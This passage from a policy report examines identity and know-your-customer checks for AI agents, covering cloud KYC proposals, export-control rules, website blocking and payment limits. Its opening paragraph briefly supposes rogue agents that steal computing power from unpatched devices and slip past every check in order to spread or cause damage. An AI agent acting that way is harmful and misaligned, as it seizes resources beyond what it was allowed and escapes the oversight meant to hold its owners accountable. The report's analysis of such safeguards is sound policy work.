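
The extra cost doesn't apply to agents that can steal computing power, and identity rules can't protect a device with an unpatched flaw. Agents on stolen machines may still have to deal with a bank, an exchange or a shop to spend ordinary money, and each can make its own checks. An agent whose only goal is to spread or cause damage can avoid all of these checks.

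Displacement is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. Where services are interchangeable, as in DNA synthesis, a few providers that don't check can make the others' checks much less effective. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that auditing cloud companies and AI developers would achieve little if many people modified and ran their own agents. Restrictions are more effective where users have few alternatives, as with access to the most capable closed models.

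### The cost to lawful users

Most people affected by identity rules would be innocent. Suppose an agent service has a million users, 100 of whom are criminals. A system that flags 95% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else would flag 95 criminals and 9,999 innocent people. If everyone flagged had to upload a passport, about 105 innocent people would do so for every criminal.

Anthropic has a policy of roughly this kind. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, from 8 July, Anthropic could ask for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. Anthropic said the checks would apply only to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. Users had already criticised the company that carries out the checks, partly for how long it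 keeps data.

Collecting identities also creates a target for thieves, and logs linked to an agent's identifier could help attackers find valuable victims. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and deter them from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas.

These are good reasons to limit identity checks to actions that can do serious harm. An agent reading a news site doesn't need a verified owner, but one renting hundreds of processors might. Services can also ask for less information, since often they only need to know that a real person is responsible for the agent. A trusted intermediary could confirm this without naming the person. The website then wouldn't learn who the user is, but the user would still have to trust the intermediary.

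### Rules in force in late 2026

Governments have done little so far to make cloud companies check who is using agents. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024), but the proposal doesn't appear to have become law. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) shows the government still processing a consultation that closed in April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) also lists the proposal as not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025.

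Export controls now require some checks on large customers. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Before then, US export controls did not stop data centres from offering remote access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. A narrower rule from January required know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for licensed chip exports to China, to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

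The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions (BIS (2026)). The rule isn't aimed at agents, but a data centre has to know who its customers are, and who owns them, to tell whether it applies. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks.

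The threshold is far too high to cover most individual agents. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold, while GLM-5.2 needs only eight high-end processors.

Official guidance on agent identity is at an early stage. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started an initiative on agent standards. It has supported a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and a request for comments on agent security, neither of which is binding.

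Website operators mostly decide for themselves how to treat unidentified agents. Some already deny access when they suspect automation, though public figures on how often this happens are hard to find. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that when many people share one agent service, a website can identify the service but not the person behind each request, so its operator may have to block all of them or none.

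Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent using a hashed user ID, a code that the service derives from the account. If outsiders can't reverse the code, a website can block an abusive user without learning who they are. The user could still return with a new account, so the protection depends on how carefully the agent service checks its customers. Rijo also reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards.

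In payments, the most concrete limits on agents come from individual companies, such as Stripe's default of $100 a month per provider. Mastercard and Visa are helping to write a shared standard through the FIDO Alliance, but it won't bind shops unless the card networks make it a condition of accepting cards, which they have the power to do. Card industry rules required HTTPS for payments long before most of the web adopted it, and a similar rule could get shops to adopt agent identity without a new law.
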